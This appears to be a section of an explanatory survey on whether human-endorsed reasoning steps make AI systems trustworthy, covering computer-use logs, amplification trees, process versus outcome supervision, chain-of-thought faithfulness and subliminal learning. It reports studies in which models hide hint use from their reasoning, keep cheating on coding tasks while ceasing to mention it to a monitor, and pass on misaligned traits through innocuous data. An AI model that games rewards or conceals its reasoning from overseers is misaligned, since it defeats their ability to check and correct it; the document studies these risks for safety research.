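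In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people using their own computers and published a step log of this kind, covering 22,625 tasks with an average of 18.6 steps each. A program condensed thousands of mouse movements and key presses into actions such as clicking or typing a phrase. It paired each click with an image of the screen from before the mouse began to move, because a later image might show the pointer already on the right button.

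Training a model directly on about 27,000 recordings worked badly. The model completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses real software. Wang and colleagues then had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write the missing reasoning in three stages:

1. Compare the screens before and after each action, and mark wrong or unnecessary steps so that the new model doesn't learn to copy them.
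2. Write the thoughts that might have led to each action, given the goal, the earlier steps and the action the person actually took.
3. Rewrite vague goals more precisely, and score the whole recording.

With this reasoning and other changes to the training, a model trained on the same amount of data completed 18.5% of the tasks. In a narrower experiment on a smaller set of recordings, replacing short thoughts with longer ones that included checks for mistakes raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%.

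Actions alone were therefore a poor basis for a capable agent, but the added reasons may not be the people's own. Claude already knew what the person had clicked when it wrote the reason. It could check its explanation against the screens and the action, but both explanations of the "Save as" click would pass that check. In some cases a model had also reworded the goal, so the statement of what the person wanted was partly a reconstruction too.

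The trained model didn't depend much on writing out its thoughts either. It completed 18.5% of the tasks when it wrote its thoughts first and 16.9% when it wrote only a short description of each action. Most of the benefit of the reasoning seems to have come from training on it. The model was also sensitive to small details that no person would treat as a reason to act differently, such as the date. With deliberate randomness switched off and only such details varying between runs, it completed about 20% of tasks in one attempt, but 38.6% at least once in 16 attempts.

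A larger model trained in a similar way completed 45.0% of tasks on a corrected version of the test. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes newer agents, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that choose how to use a computer, for instance by running code instead of using the mouse and keyboard, so recordings of people clicking cover less of what these agents do.

### Sensible steps in a tree that goes wrong

Even well-chosen steps can add up to a bad result in a large tree, because nobody sees the whole.

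Suppose the root question is "What is the most convincing argument for this investment?" People generate candidate arguments, compare them two at a time and keep the more convincing one. Each comparison is reasonable. But suppose one argument in 10,000 is false and more convincing than any true one. With 10 candidates, the tree has a 0.1% chance of finding such an argument. With 100,000, it is almost certain to find one and return it as the answer, even though people follow the same steps.

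Ought proposed reflection from inside the tree as a remedy. Someone could then ask how many candidates the tree had compared and treat the winner with suspicion. A worker could also look at the questions above their own to learn what the answer was for, which would restore some of the missing purpose. In one of Ought's examples, a worker learns this way that the asker needs an area in square metres.

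Ought doubted that reflection would be enough. Nobody can read more than a small part of a large tree, so people would have to divide up the inspection too, and they could again miss something that isn't visible in any single part. A system that could reason well about large computations could repair its own, but it might need that ability before reflection worked. Counting candidates is easy to divide among many people, but deciding whether a search has produced an honest argument or merely a persuasive one is much harder to divide.

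### Yudkowsky and Christiano on imperfect imitation

In March 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long criticism of Christiano's approach, and Christiano replied to many of its points. Yudkowsky began by observing that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room who knows no Chinese produces Chinese replies by following written rules. Even if the whole room understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Yudkowsky argued that people who each handle a fragment similarly can't apply their good intentions to a plan that only the tree as a whole understands.

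Yudkowsky gave the example of a large group of people trying to invent Hessian-free optimization, an advanced method for training neural networks, when each person starts out knowing only arithmetic and has one day to work. They might succeed by carrying out the steps of a program that none of them understood, but then they couldn't tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

Christiano agreed that good parts are not enough, and thought the danger came from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing it, and repeat. He conceded that if combining them did introduce it, the plan would not have solved the problem. The two therefore disagreed largely about whether people can break down difficult work without creating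 a harmful search. Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks where they expected different results.

Yudkowsky saw promise in exact imitation. Tests can confirm that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but they can't rule out that it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals. An honest programmer wouldn't write such a program, so an exact imitation of one wouldn't either.

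But real imitations are inexact. A copy of Christiano that was only slightly less clever would probably be safe, but a copy that merely passed for human could differ from people in any way that a judge failed to notice. Yudkowsky also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. For example, beating a great Go player of the past is easier than playing so much like them that a scholar can't tell the difference. An AI that could imitate people closely enough might already be dangerous, so developers would first need some other way to make it safe.

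Christiano expected imitators to make many mistakes, and aimed for a design in which those mistakes would make the system less competent but not harmful. This would require a stronger overseer with some insight into the weaker model's reasoning, and ways to find the situations where a model would behave badly. Christiano said the approach would probably fail if either turned out to be impossible.

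Accepting this answer means giving up much of the original argument, which relied on people having endorsed the steps. If people can trust an imitator only after examining its internal workings, the log provides training examples but little of the reason to trust the imitator.

### Wentworth's criticism and the replies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in a deliberately one-sided 2022 post that people are bad at dividing up problems. Much of the evidence came from ordinary work. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expected them to write a worse contract together than an owner who knew the law would write alone. People have had good financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries. Wentworth also thought that most people in real bureaucracies honestly try to help, but that bureaucracies work badly because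 coordination is difficult.

Ought's Relay experiment seemed to confirm this. A participant told Wentworth that the shared documents were mostly useless, and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the problem alone.

Wentworth also described how a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong. Somebody deep in the tree replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives a persuasive but mistaken argument. Each reader is more likely to pass on a more persuasive message, so a very large tree selects for persuasiveness.

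A rough calculation shows when this becomes serious. Suppose each question has two subquestions, one reply in a million starts such a message, and each reader passes it on with probability q. There are 2^k workspaces k levels below the root, and a message from that depth needs k people to pass it on. In a tree with d levels below the root, the average number of messages that reach the final answer is

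0.000001 × [(2q) + (2q)² + … + (2q)^d]

| Levels below the root | Readers pass on 40% | Readers pass on 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.000004 | 0.009 |
| 60 | 0.000004 | 0.34 |
| 80 | 0.000004 | 13 |

The size of the tree hardly matters if readers pass on fewer than half of these messages, but if they pass on more than half, some will reach the root of a large enough tree. Nobody could run a tree with 80 levels in full, and it is unclear whether a distilled model would reproduce this effect. Wentworth thought people who watched for such messages might avoid the problem, and he was more hopeful about trees whose members could check their claims by experiment.

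Wei Dai replied that, according to economic theories, most of the inefficiency of organisations comes from people's differing interests, which copies of one person wouldn't have. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people with a shared goal still had coordination problems, because people need information as well as goodwill to work out which contributions matter.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that when one model works at every node, its developers need to work out good procedures only once, whereas an organisation has to teach them to every employee. Wentworth accepted this but thought that somebody should test it. Shah also argued that trees could become far larger than any organisation and use different strategies. Wentworth replied that organisations usually get worse as they grow. The Relay results hadn't surprised Shah, who had predicted before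 the experiment that one of the harder problems would take over 50 times as long in ten-minute turns, and thought that easier problems or longer turns would work better.

Language models can now use the same procedure at every node, with mixed results. Recursion helped GPT-5 compare all the pairs in a list, but made GPT-5.1 far worse at applying an airline's rules. Applying rules to a case resembles drafting Wentworth's contract, because somebody has to consider the rules and the circumstances together.

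### Supervising steps and supervising results

If endorsing steps is worthwhile, models that learn from human steps should reason better than models that learn only from results. Uesato and colleagues made the first thorough comparison on a task in ordinary language, using a model with 70 billion parameters and a set of grade-school word problems with written solutions.

Some versions learned to imitate the human solutions step by step, while others learned from whether their final answers were right. Each version then produced 96 solutions to every problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a second model that served as a checker. People looked for wrong steps in solutions whose final answers were correct:

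| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Wrong step despite a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Checker trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Checker trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Checker trained on ratings of steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

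Training on final answers gave almost as many correct answers and needed far less human writing, but the reasoning was worse. In one example, a model asked how many face masks somebody uses in two days wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12. People who read only the answers would have missed the error. The figures in the last column are uncertain because the raters often disagreed.

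Surprisingly, the checker trained on final answers agreed with people's ratings of the steps more often (85%) than with the labels it was trained on (77%). Recognising a good step was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. Using such a checker to reward a model, instead of rewarding correct answers directly, reduced the model's rate of wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%.

In mathematics, rewarding correct answers also encourages good reasoning, because bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer. Uesato and colleagues warned against expecting this in other fields, where bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant raises its ratings by manipulating users.

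More recent work on agents supports this warning. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models to judge whole solutions, rewarding them only for the final verdict. The models also became better at finding the first wrong step. On agent tasks, they improved by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model, but the gains were smaller and less consistent than in mathematics. Agents often fail because they leave out an action, collect too little evidence or explore without making progress. These failures are a problem for the argument from endorsed steps, because there may be no bad step to reject. For example, an agent can fail to check a patient's allergies even though each action it does take is sensible.

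People also can't rate every step that a large system takes, so developers train a model to predict human ratings. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a model can be biased or overconfident, and that the system in training can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. A reward for correct final answers is harder to exploit if there is a reliable way to check them. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), feedback on steps can also encourage long or unnecessary reasoning. A step may therefore score well even if a person would not endorse it.

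### Whether written steps show how a model reached its answer

People can endorse only the steps they can read. In Patchwork, only the recorded actions moved the computation forward. But a language model can write down one line of reasoning and reach its answer in another way, since most of its computation happens inside the network. Uesato and colleagues warned of this in their own models, and made an exception only for systems that keep each step strictly separate.

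In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, and the rates may not apply to current ones. The experiment still shows that reasoning can look complete to a reader while leaving out what changed the answer.

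Rewarding acceptable reasoning can make this worse. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. At first, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat, and a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. When the researchers heavily penalised such thoughts, the model kept cheating but stopped writing that it would. People reading the steps after that would have approved many that they should have rejected.

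A tree of separate calls offers some protection, because a worker can't use information that never reaches its workspace. Smaller steps only limit the problem, though, because each worker can still hide how it arrived at its own reply.

### Traits that a reader cannot see in the data

Training on a model's steps can also pass on traits that aren't visible in them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although no sequence mentioned an animal.

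The same thing happened with written reasoning. The researchers deliberately made a model misaligned, meaning that it behaved in harmful ways, and had it solve mathematical problems step by step. They kept only solutions with correct answers and no sign of misalignment. A model trained on these solutions gave harmful replies to about 10% of unrelated questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on ordinary solutions.

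The effect mostly disappeared when the two models had different origins, so it probably doesn't apply to a log of human steps and may be weak when one model is trained on the traces of a very different one. It matters more when a developer uses one version of a model to generate traces for another version built on the same base.

Reading the data more carefully would not have helped, since the researchers found no visible sign of the trait. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) likewise showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A developer who trains on a model's traces therefore has to test how the new model behaves, even if people have read and approved every step.
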